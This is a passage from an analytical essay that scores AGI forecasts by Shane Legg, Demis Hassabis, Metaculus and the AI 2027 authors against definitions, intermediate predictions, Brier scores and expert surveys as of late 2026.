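- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each

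The system also has to be integrated enough to explain its exam answers or report its progress on the model car, so developers can't just combine four specialised programs. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The developers' statement is the weakest of these, since they have the most to gain. In mid-2026 the question was still open, with about 1,900 forecasters and a median date of November 2030.

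### Applying the standards in December 2026

| Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | Probably unmet |
| Legg's full AGI | Probably unmet |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Probably met |
| 99th percentile (Shah and colleagues) | Undecidable, but probably unmet |
| Hassabis's Einstein test | Undecidable for existing models |
| Metaculus's first general AI system | Unmet |

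The best evidence for minimal AGI is the range of things a single model can now do. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, describes a video in which GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says it can also lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return. Most people could not do all of that. But OpenAI chose these tasks, whereas the second stage of Legg's test uses tasks chosen by people trying to make the machine fail. Fried also cautions that it was not yet clear how well Astra would do such work in the real world without critical errors.

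The best evidence against this is the kind of gap Legg designed his test to expose. In the December 2025 episode, he gave visual reasoning as one example. Models could recognise a car, but they were unreliable at judging which of two cars was bigger when one was further away, and they had trouble counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. People find these tasks easy, so a system that failed even one of them would fail his test. Legg saw no fundamental obstacle and expected developers to close these gaps over a number of years.

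Models have improved a lot since then, and some of his examples may already be out of date. But he also spoke of a long tail of other things that models still did worse than people, and closing all those gaps takes time. No one appears to have given a model either stage of his test, so the verdict can't be firmer than "probably".

The other main gap he named was continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills over a long period, as people do in a new job. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* shows that in June 2026 forecasters gave only a 17% chance of a major breakthrough in this by the end of the year. Although this is only opinion, it suggests that few people following the subject thought the problem was nearly solved.

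A system that falls short of minimal AGI can't be full AGI, so the second verdict follows from the first. Models can already do some things that very few people can. Fried reports, for instance, that Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. But Legg's definition of full AGI requires the whole range of human thought, including composing symphonies, so success in one field is not enough.

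Competent AGI is an easier standard to meet because a system can be bad at some things and still qualify. *Futures of Intelligence* placed the leading models firmly in the "Competent" band in early 2026, and they have improved a good deal since. Anyone who denies that they qualify has to argue that weak continual learning rules them out. That argument is possible because Morris and colleagues specifically mention learning new skills.

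It is harder to tell whether models meet the 99th-percentile standard. They clearly reach it in parts of mathematics, but the best professionals keep learning in their jobs for years, and Legg thought models were bad at that. Nobody has ranked the models against skilled adults across all kinds of non-physical work, and it is unclear how many gaps a system may have and still cover "a wide range".

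The Einstein test does not apply to existing models, because they have been trained on text about general relativity. Someone would have to train a new model only on text from before 1912, and far less of that text exists than developers now use. If the new model failed, the shortage of text might be the reason.

The model car requirement in Metaculus's question has not been met. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, as the controller of a simulated humanoid, and it succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. Google DeepMind did better in November, when its real humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, but packing parts is much less demanding than assembling a small, intricate kit. The exam condition is also flawed. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*,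 Gema and colleagues (2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked in Hendrycks's set. A system that knew all the right answers might therefore score below the required 75% in virology and, on a strict reading of the rule, fail the condition.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, briefed reporters. Fried reports Brockman's answer when asked whether the model could mark the arrival of AGI: "I think it might be about this model." Brockman closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes a firmer remark by Brockman from the Washington Post, "I think we're there." Brockman also invited readers to decide for themselves.

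*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in The New Stack that makes the claim look even less definite. In the report, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and that it was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

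Journalists disagreed about whose claim this was. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company considered Astra the likely onset of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI and that the view was Brockman's own. Horne's account fits Brockman's recorded words better. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of GPT-5's release, that the model was AGI, and the question resolved "no" easily. The same question about Astra would have caused a long argument, even though it is only about what a company said.

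Franzen also quotes the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman's claim is hard to defend on that definition, because the charter does not exclude physical work, where robots still do badly, and a video of a model doing office tasks is far from enough to show that it outperforms people at most paid work. Constantin gives a vaguer OpenAI definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans. Someone could defend the claim on this definition, since Astra surely knows more than anybody alive, but only by giving knowledge much more weight than the ability to learn a new job.

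Legg thought that same month that it was premature to say AGI had arrived, and in October Hassabis still put it two to three years away. Both work for a competitor of OpenAI, so they have some reason not to concede the point, but their standards for AGI do support their conclusions. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one.

Legg expects the argument over what AGI means to fade. In the Google DeepMind episode he guessed that AI systems would become so broadly capable that people would just call them AGI, and the term would come to mean those systems. He may well be right about how people will talk. But a judge in 2035 who relied on ordinary usage would be defining AGI as whatever had been built, and almost any forecast of AGI for the late 2020s would come out true.

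### Drift and clarification

People refine definitions for good reasons, so a change of wording doesn't prove cheating. One way to check a new wording is to apply it to cases that people could already judge confidently when the prediction was made. The new wording is a clarification if it keeps those verdicts and only makes doubtful cases clearer. If it reverses some of them, the definition has drifted. In 2009 nearly everyone would have said that a completely paralysed physicist had human-level general intelligence, so a later definition of AGI that leaves out physical work looks like a clarification. Hardly anyone would have said the same of a machine that could only prove theorems, so a definition that counted such a machine as AGI would have drifted.

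It also matters when a forecaster changed a definition and whom the change helped. One who tightens a definition years before the deadline, says so, and applies it to his old predictions deserves more trust than one who revises it on the day of a product launch.

Legg's "minimal AGI" clarifies what he was already forecasting. The term invites suspicion because the adjective is new and the date is close, and critics often accuse AI forecasters of lowering the bar as their dates approach. But he had given Patel almost the same definition in 2023, including the idea of people searching for failures and finding none. "Roughly human level" can also naturally be read as the level of a typical person. Legg admitted in the podcast that perhaps he should have defined AGI when he suggested the name to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. At the time he thought of it as a field of study, but people online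 then began asking when AGI would arrive. He and Goertzel later learnt that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term in 1997, with a definition based on the work people do in industry and elsewhere. Because Legg's clarification makes his forecast easier to satisfy, a fair scorer would also report the result for full AGI.

The charge of lowering the bar applies better to Brockman. The charter sets a demanding condition, and at a product launch he replaced it with a concept so loose that each reader could apply it differently. Hassabis, another believer, has raised the bar, since the Einstein test is much harder than anything "human-level" suggested in 2010.

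The opposite accusation, that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, has some merit. Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, with four conditions. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), a summary of a post by the management professor Ethan Mollick, different models had reportedly met three of them by February 2026: a weak form of the Turing test, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, and a good score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Only a classic Atari game remained. Few people took this to mean that AGI was three-quarters achieved. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a letter written at the start of the year, instead argues that the traditional Turing test can't reliably detect AGI and proposes a replacement.

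Whether that is unfair depends on what the sceptic said beforehand. Someone who called the Turing test sufficient and withdrew it after a machine passed has moved the bar, while someone who treated it as a rough sign has learnt that it was a poor one. In people, clever conversation goes with many other abilities, and it was reasonable to expect the same of machines until their abilities turned out to be so uneven. Some doubts are above suspicion because they are raised before the test is passed. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a tiny market whose creator worried that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might satisfy all four conditions. While the Metaculus question was still open, the market gave a 76% chance that it was too weak.

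A test can change while the standard stays the same. François Chollet, who created ARC, a series of puzzle tests for AI, wrote in December 2024 that AGI will be here when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He and his colleagues have since replaced their puzzles twice, which his rule requires, so they haven't moved the goalposts. His rule is nearly the same as the second stage of Legg's test, but Legg's version has the advantage of ending the search after a few months. Without a deadline, a determined sceptic could keep searching for ever, because any system, like any person, will eventually fail at something easy.

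## Checking a prediction before its deadline

When Hassabis said in 2024 that DeepMind's twenty-year project was on track, he could have meant that what the founders expected by then had happened, that he still expected AGI by about 2030, or that AI was improving as fast as the founders had projected. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a railway company can finish its first ten stations on time and keep promising the same opening date before it has started any of the difficult tunnelling.

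A reader can check a long-range forecast before its deadline by grading the forecaster's shorter-range predictions, seeing whether the forecast date keeps moving, or comparing measured progress with a predicted curve. DeepMind's founders provided material for the first two checks but very little for the third.

### Legg's intermediate predictions

Intermediate predictions are useful because they come due while people can still act on the results, but few forecasters make them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the AI company Anthropic some credit for naming a date at all, but expresses regret that the company made no predictions for the period before then. Redwood therefore had to work out what earlier progress the forecast would require. Legg made several intermediate predictions, most of which have come due.

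In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10^18 FLOPS (calculations per second) by 2020. His graph used scores on LINPACK, a test in which a computer solves a huge set of equations using 64-bit numbers. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by the same test. When he was writing, the record was about 1.8 × 10^15. In November 2020 it was 4.4 × 10^17, held by Japan's Fugaku. The first machine on the list to pass 10^18 was the American Frontier, in 2022. If "by 2020" means by the start of that year, the record was about a seventh of what he predicted.

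This error is fairly small for a quantity that he expected to grow more than 500-fold. But the prediction was not daring. Legg mentioned that IBM was already discussing how to build such a machine, and that most people in the field seemed to think the target achievable. Even an exactly correct prediction would have shown that he followed supercomputing news, but not much about his judgement of AGI.

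He also expected 10^20 FLOPS before 2030. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists the LINPACK record as 2.198 × 10^18 FLOPS, held by LineShine, a new machine in Shenzhen. The record would have to grow 45-fold in three and a half years, doubling every seven or eight months. Its last doubling took four years, so the prediction will almost certainly fail on this benchmark.

But Legg's prediction came true years early if it is judged by AI clusters instead. Training a neural network doesn't require 64-bit numbers, and chips can do far more calculations per second with 16-bit or 8-bit ones. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 calculations per second at 16 bits, so 100,000 of them have a combined peak of roughly 10^20. Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of that size in 2024. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third to a half of the peak, but companies have built larger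 clusters since.

Supercomputer speed can also be measured in other ways. HPE (2025), which makes several of the fastest supercomputers, describes a mixed-precision version of LINPACK as tracking the convergence of supercomputing and AI. Fugaku passed 10^18 on that test in 2020, the year Legg predicted a machine would. On a harder test meant to resemble scientific work, TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives LineShine 2.2 × 10^16, 1% of its LINPACK score.

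Legg specified LINPACK, so a scorer has to record one narrow miss and one probable large miss. But he made the predictions to estimate how much computing power AGI researchers would have, and the low-precision figures are better for that purpose. LineShine reached its score with ordinary processors only, according to TOP500 (2026), whereas AI companies train their leading models on graphics chips and similar accelerators. Although he forecast LINPACK scores, Legg had noticed the beginning of this shift. In the same post, he wrote that a PC with two good graphics cards could reach about 10^13 FLOPS, and that such cards could train one kind of neural network about a hundred times faster than a normal processor.

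His next prediction was about algorithms. He guessed that within ten years, by the end of 2019, researchers would have built learned models good enough to "essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI". The cortex is the brain's outer layer, which handles much of perception, language and planning. Nobody can strictly confirm that a model fills this role until an AGI exists, but Legg was broadly right about the approach. Developers now build their most capable systems around large learned models, and Hassabis told Patel in 2024 that he expected such models to be part of the final AGI system, though he thought it would also need planning and search. None of the techniques Legg listed, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis, became the basis of those models. His date also seems to have been too early. The best-known language model of 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2, wrote fluent paragraphs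 but couldn't see, hear or act, and Hassabis recalls that around then he would have said AI might need another breakthrough.

Legg added in the same post that neuroscientists studying the cortex would probably be of little use to AGI researchers for at least five years. That prediction has held up fairly well, although Hassabis credits neuroscience more generally with inspiring attention (which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input) and experience replay (which lets a system learn again from stored memories).

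At the end of 2011 Legg made a more specific prediction, that he would see "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He listed what it would be able to do, which makes this the easiest of his predictions about AI itself to score. No single system in 2019 had all the abilities on his list. The usual candidate for a proto-AGI is Gato, a single neural network that DeepMind announced in May 2022 and that could attempt about 600 tasks.

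| Ability on Legg's list | Gato |
|---|---|
| Basic vision | Yes. It captioned images and played Atari games from the screen |
| Basic sound processing | No |
| Basic movement control | Yes. It stacked blocks with a real robot arm |
| Basic language | Just about. It could chat, but its answers were often superficial or wrong |
| Abilities essentially learnt | Yes, by imitating examples, many of them from specialised AI systems |
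| Simple problems, including novel ones | Partly. It succeeded about half the time at stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes |

If the scorer forgives the lack of sound, the prediction came true more than two years late. Legg predicted that he would see a proto-AGI, and forecasters don't get credit for systems that people could have built but didn't. So it doesn't help his score that a laboratory could arguably have built something like Gato in 2019, when separate systems could already do most of these things and nobody had tried very hard to combine them.

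The last of these predictions has no fixed date. The 2011 interviewer asked Legg for a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years. He said we would be "getting close" once a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceived, and transfer its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind managed the first half by 2015, with an algorithm that learned dozens of Atari games from the pixels, but it trained a separate network for each game, so nothing carried over. Transfer took much longer. In March 2024 DeepMind described SIMA, an agent that followed instructions in several commercial video games. When its developers left one game out of the training, SIMA did nearly as well in that game, on average, as a version trained on that game alone. If this counts, Legg's five years end in early 2029. A strict scorer could object that SIMA carried out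 short instructions, such as climbing a ladder, rather than playing whole games.

Legg's predictions that can be scored were too early by a similar factor. His graph put the first 10^18 FLOPS machine in 2019, and it came in 2022, so the wait was about 1.3 times as long as he expected. If Gato counts as the proto-AGI, that wait was also about 1.3 times as long. Stretching the median wait in his 2009 forecast by the same factor would move it from the middle of 2027 to late 2032. This correction is crude because it rests on two cases, one of which comes out differently under another measure of computing speed. Still, it's better than ignoring his errors, and he doesn't seem to have been wildly wrong.

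A weakness of intermediate predictions is that grading them takes a lot of judgement. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. It partly addresses the weakness by specifying in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so a reader who distrusts the grader can check later.

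### Whether the date keeps moving

A graph of a forecaster's successive predictions can show whether the predicted date keeps getting later, as in the old joke that some technologies are always twenty years away. The horizontal axis shows the year the forecaster made each prediction, and the vertical axis shows the predicted year. If the forecaster sticks to one date, the line is flat. If the forecaster always says "twenty years", the line rises by one year every year, and the forecaster never has to admit a mistake. The line falls if the forecaster keeps bringing the date forward.

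If Hassabis were always twenty years away, he would now be predicting AGI in 2046. His actual statements are quite different.

| When | What Hassabis said | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | He would not be surprised by AGI-like systems within the next decade | By early 2034 |
| For a long time before 2026 | At least five to ten years | About 2030 to 2035, if he said it in 2025 |
| April 2026 | "A very good chance" within five years | By spring 2031 |
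| June 2026 | About 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The second row comes from *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese technology article that gives no exact date for the forecast. The midpoint of Hassabis's forecast range moved from about 2033 to about 2029 in little more than a year. He acknowledged the shift in October, telling the Wall Street Journal that he was "updating nearer and nearer".

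The details are less certain than they look in the table. Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures, and that some report longer estimates from two events at the start of 2026. Reporters also convert predicted dates into numbers of years from the present. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, gives his June statement as three to five years with an error of at most one year, but in the transcript of the talk he names 2030. The difference is small here, but a few such conversions could create an apparent trend or hide a real one.

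Even so, Hassabis passes this test easily, because he hasn't kept moving his forecast later as time passed. In 2025, DeepMind's date of 2030 was at the early end of his range. By October 2026, his whole range was before 2030.

A falling line shows that the forecaster has become more optimistic, not that the date is right. The forecaster may be responding to good evidence, or to the mood of an industry in which everyone else is bringing dates forward too. Legg's line has stayed almost flat at 2028, which is consistent both with his having been right from the start and with his never changing his mind.

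Whether a forecaster's dates seem to be moving earlier or later also depends on the period examined. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives an unusually complete history for Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020, and 2027 from the end of 2022. It then moved later during 2025, reaching December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then back to 2035. Kokotajlo's date therefore moved more than three years later during 2025, but about four decades earlier over the whole period. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports another move earlier. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had changed his date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to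 mid-2028.

Some of the early points on this graph are guesses. Lifland tentatively inferred the 2070 point from a 30% chance by 2040 that Kokotajlo had given on Metaculus, and Kokotajlo's 2030 originally referred to a "point of no return", which might not coincide with AGI. Newspapers also compared the scenario's 2027, which was only the authors' most likely year (their mode), with their new median, so a good part of the reported delay came from the change of statistic.

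### Measuring the pace

If a forecaster has published a detailed path to AGI, readers can compare the pace of actual progress with the pace it predicted. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is well suited to this because it contains numerical predictions for particular months. It described AI systems taking over coding at the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence (abilities far beyond any human's) by the end of that year.

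The AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February 2026. It estimates a pace for each predicted quantity, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. It concludes that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The scenario put the crucial year 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and when they included that slowdown, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

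The 65% is an average of very different results. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. But OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The value of the leading AI company reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

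The overall figure depends heavily on how these results are combined. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the average across all fifteen is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors preferred to average by category, because they thought computing power was less informative than what AI developers could do with it. That reason is sensible, and the choice counts in their favour because it produced the less flattering figure.

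One of the most important results depends on whether an error by the forecasters is corrected. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the coding tasks they can complete, judged by how long the tasks take people. The forecasters originally published a wrongly drawn curve for this measure, and progress was at 66% of the pace it predicted. Against the corrected curve, the same measurements put progress at 104%.

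In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70% to 90%. This time it left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on software bugs, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Removing old predictions is reasonable when estimating how fast things are moving now. Progress may well have accelerated, but the rise from 65% to the new midpoint of 80% isn't a reliable measure of it, because the two grades cover different predictions.

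The authors were also grading their own work. They seem to have done so fairly, conceding that their section on mid-2026, in which China concentrates its AI development in a national project, was more of a miss, and that their worst numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI. But less precise predictions left them room to grade generously. The scenario had coding agents taking instructions through office chat programs. The authors didn't think this had become especially common, but decided that the spirit of the prediction was correct. A reader commenting on the February grading complained that the authors had described a close race between AI companies without naming the company in front.

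DeepMind's project can't be graded this way, because its founders published no curve for AI abilities. The nearest thing is Legg's supercomputer graph. If the LINPACK record had risen steadily from 10^18 at the start of 2020 to 10^20 at the start of 2030, it would have been about nine times the actual record in mid-2026. Anyone who says the project is on pace is comparing the present with a path that the founders didn't publish.

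### What waiting does to the odds

Time passing without AGI is also evidence, and it had already weakened Legg's old forecasts by December 2025. According to Legg, AGI had still not arrived in September 2026. If it doesn't arrive in the last weeks of the year either, what chance do his old forecasts imply of it arriving by the end of 2030, when DeepMind's twenty years are up?

Write F(2026) for the chance that a forecast originally gave to arrival by the end of 2026, and F(2030) for the chance by the end of 2030. Then

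updated chance = (F(2030) − F(2026)) / (1 − F(2026)).

The top line is the probability that the forecast put on 2027 to 2030. The bottom line is everything that is still possible.

Both numbers come from the log-normal curves reconstructed earlier. In the 2009 version, the median wait was 17.4 years from January 2010, with a spread of 0.34. The end of 2026 is 17 years after that start date, and ln(17/17.4)/0.34 is about −0.07. On the standard normal curve, 47% of the probability lies below that point. For the end of 2030, 21 years after the start date, the same formula gives 0.54, which corresponds to 71%. The calculation for the 2011 interview is the same, but with a median wait of 17 years from mid-2011 and a spread of 0.67.

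| | Blog, 2009 | Interview, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2026 | 47.0% | 44.5% |
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 70.6% | 58.1% |
| Probability on 2027 to 2030 | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Probability still possible after 2026 | 53.0% | 55.5% |
| Updated chance by the end of 2030 | 45% | 25% |

The years that have passed without AGI are therefore enough to lower the probability of DeepMind's date from above 50% to below 50% in both versions of the forecast. Returning the 2009 forecast to 71% would require other evidence that was three times as likely to appear if AGI was coming by 2030 as if it wasn't. Returning the 2011 forecast to 58% would require a factor of about four. The improvement in AI since 2011 may easily be evidence that strong, but then the support for the date comes from the newer evidence.

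Waiting also affects how much to trust the forecaster. It helps to compare Legg with a sceptic, though not to choose between his two versions, since both gave a little over an even chance that AGI would not have arrived by now. Suppose someone in 2009 gave equal weight to Legg's blog forecast and to a colleague who was sure that AGI would not arrive before 2050. She would have put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 35%. By the end of 2026, the colleague has been right about every year, while Legg's forecast gave only a 53% chance of no AGI by then. Her weight on Legg falls from a half to about 35%, and her chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls to 15%. She too would have to adjust this for everything she has seen AI do since 2009, which would make the colleague's certainty look much worse.

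The same arithmetic complicates the moving-date test. The median dates below follow from Legg's two forecasts if we learn nothing over the years except that AGI has not yet arrived.

| At the start of | Median, 2009 version | Median, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Late 2027 | Late 2030 |
| 2024 | Mid-2029 | End of 2033 |
| 2027 | Mid-2031 | Late 2036 |

In the 2011 version, AGI is about eleven years away as of 2020, ten as of 2024 and still nearly ten as of 2027. An honest forecaster who followed the rules of probability would look just like the person in the joke. A date that keeps receding may only mean that the forecaster was very uncertain to begin with and has seen nothing to change her mind, so it is not in itself a sign of bad faith. It is suspicious when a forecaster reports a lot of encouraging progress every year and still gives the same number of years to go.

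### Why the last step may not follow

The fact that AI keeps passing milestones on time would suggest that AGI will also arrive on time only if the milestones measure the distance to AGI, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

Developers can often predict a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its training data, before they train it. But Hassabis said in a 2024 interview that this doesn't always translate into the abilities people care about, such as mathematics, and that predictions sometimes fail when they reach too far beyond existing models. He called the link between what developers measure and what they want "not a perfectly understood mapping". If this makes the next model's abilities hard to predict, it must make a forecast that runs to 2030 even less certain.

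Even a good measure may have no obvious threshold for when a prediction has come true. The AI Futures Project used to predict automated coding by extending METR's trend in the length of tasks. In August 2026 its forecasters said they didn't know what length of task would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be. They now give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and they also use AI companies' revenue to a lesser extent. All these methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

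The definition of AGI makes the problem worse, because a machine fails Legg's test for minimal AGI if there is even one ordinary task it can't do. Suppose 20 such gaps remain, and each has a 95% chance of closing by the end of 2030. If they close independently, the chance that all of them close by then is 0.95^20, or 36%. In practice one improvement often closes several gaps, so the true figure would be higher. Still, a system could pass nearly every milestone on schedule and then be held up for years by whatever it does worst, as happened with driverless cars.

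Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect AGI to be far off because she doubts that benchmarks track progress towards it, not because she expects low scores. Rising scores don't refute her forecast.

The last step could also come sooner than the milestones suggest. If AI systems begin to do much of the research themselves, progress may speed up when a steady trend would still put the goal several years away. The AI Futures Project builds this possibility into its forecasts. One of its forecasters, Brendan, also thinks it plausible that the main obstacle for companies will no longer be technical skill but whether they can trust what their systems do. Neither possibility would show up in a graph of computing speed or exam results. For the years up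 to 2030, tracking the abilities at which AI is worst, such as learning a job over several months, would be more informative than counting the ones it has mastered.

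## Comparing it with the record of surveys and forecasting tournaments

Legg's early predictions took about 1.3 times as long to come true as he expected. Whether that is a good record depends on how other people did. If most forecasters of the time were off by a factor of three, he did well, but if a simple rule of thumb would have come closer, his expertise added little. We can compare him with databases of old predictions, surveys of AI experts and tournaments that reward accurate probabilities.

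### Scores and baselines

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between what the forecaster said and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. Suppose a forecaster answers three questions about the coming year.

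| Event | Her probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot passes a driving test | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A computer-written song reaches the top ten | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| A machine wins a cookery contest | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The gaps add up to 0.89, so her Brier score is 0.30. She would have got a better score, 0.25, by answering 50% to every question.

The squaring makes honesty the best policy. If she believes an event has probability q but says p, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to

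(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is zero when she says what she believes. She can't change the second part, which depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for a toss-up and about 0.01 for a one-in-a-hundred event.

A Brier score means little by itself. If five out of a hundred unlikely events happen, a forecaster who scores 0.10 looks excellent next to someone who said 50% every time and scored 0.25, but someone who said 5% every time would have scored under 0.05. Scores are worth comparing only when the forecasters answered the same questions, and a useful comparison includes a simple rule, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue".

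### Predictions that people volunteered

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the best-known database of AGI predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had compiled it by searching the literature back to the 1950s. They found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint where the predictor gave a range.

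The experts often disagreed by fifty years. About a third of them, 21 out of 62, put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, and so did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little evidence for it. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

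DeepMind's forecast of twenty years is in the middle of that cluster, as is Legg's mean of 2028, which was nineteen years away when he published it. Twenty years was close to the stock answer among people who volunteered predictions, so giving it takes no special insight, though it could still be right.

Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) most quotable finding, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry, which matched the supposed number of experts. The "non-experts" therefore included AI researchers who had given reasons for their dates, and several people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared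 in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions.

| Predictors | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Each group is small, but the groups do seem to differ. People working on AGI, as Legg was, were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. The correction doesn't show that the experts' predictions are reliable, because the experts still disagree with one another and the failed predictions are still wrong.

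AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) tried to estimate how much the selection bias that Legg conceded to Shulman distorts the dates. It suggested that optimists entering the field might make a group's median date around two decades earlier, and that the greater tendency of people with early dates to announce them might make it earlier by a bit less than another decade. Both adjustments would apply to Legg, and together they would have moved his 2028 to about the 2050s. Given the progress since then, that correction looks too large, though we can't be sure until AGI arrives.

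### What AI researchers said when asked

Surveys reach people who would never have volunteered a date, and their answers have often been more cautious than the field's reputation suggests. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from about 1972. Asked how long adult human-level intelligence in machines would take, 17% chose twenty years, 19% chose fifty and 25% chose more than fifty. The published figures don't add up to 100%. The most common answer, more than fifty years, hasn't been proved wrong. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of voters thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said "never".

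In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled four groups, asking for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents were asked to assume that no major disaster interrupted science. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
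|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| People at AGI conferences (72 replies) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Most-cited AI researchers (29 replies) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Legg in 2011, for comparison | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |

Legg's middle date was twelve years earlier than the poll's, though he answered a similar question at about the same time. The poll itself was probably skewed toward early dates. People from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies, partly because 65% of them answered, compared with 29% of the most-cited researchers. The other two groups, attendees of a conference on the theory of AI and members of a Greek AI association, had medians of 2048 and 2050. The choice of average affects the result even more than the choice of group. The overall mean for the 50% date was 2081, even excluding the seven people who ticked "never", because a few others named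 very distant years.

The poll's accuracy can't be judged yet, because only its 10% date has passed. Anyone scoring AI researchers before AGI arrives has to use their answers to smaller questions.

### One survey, two verdicts

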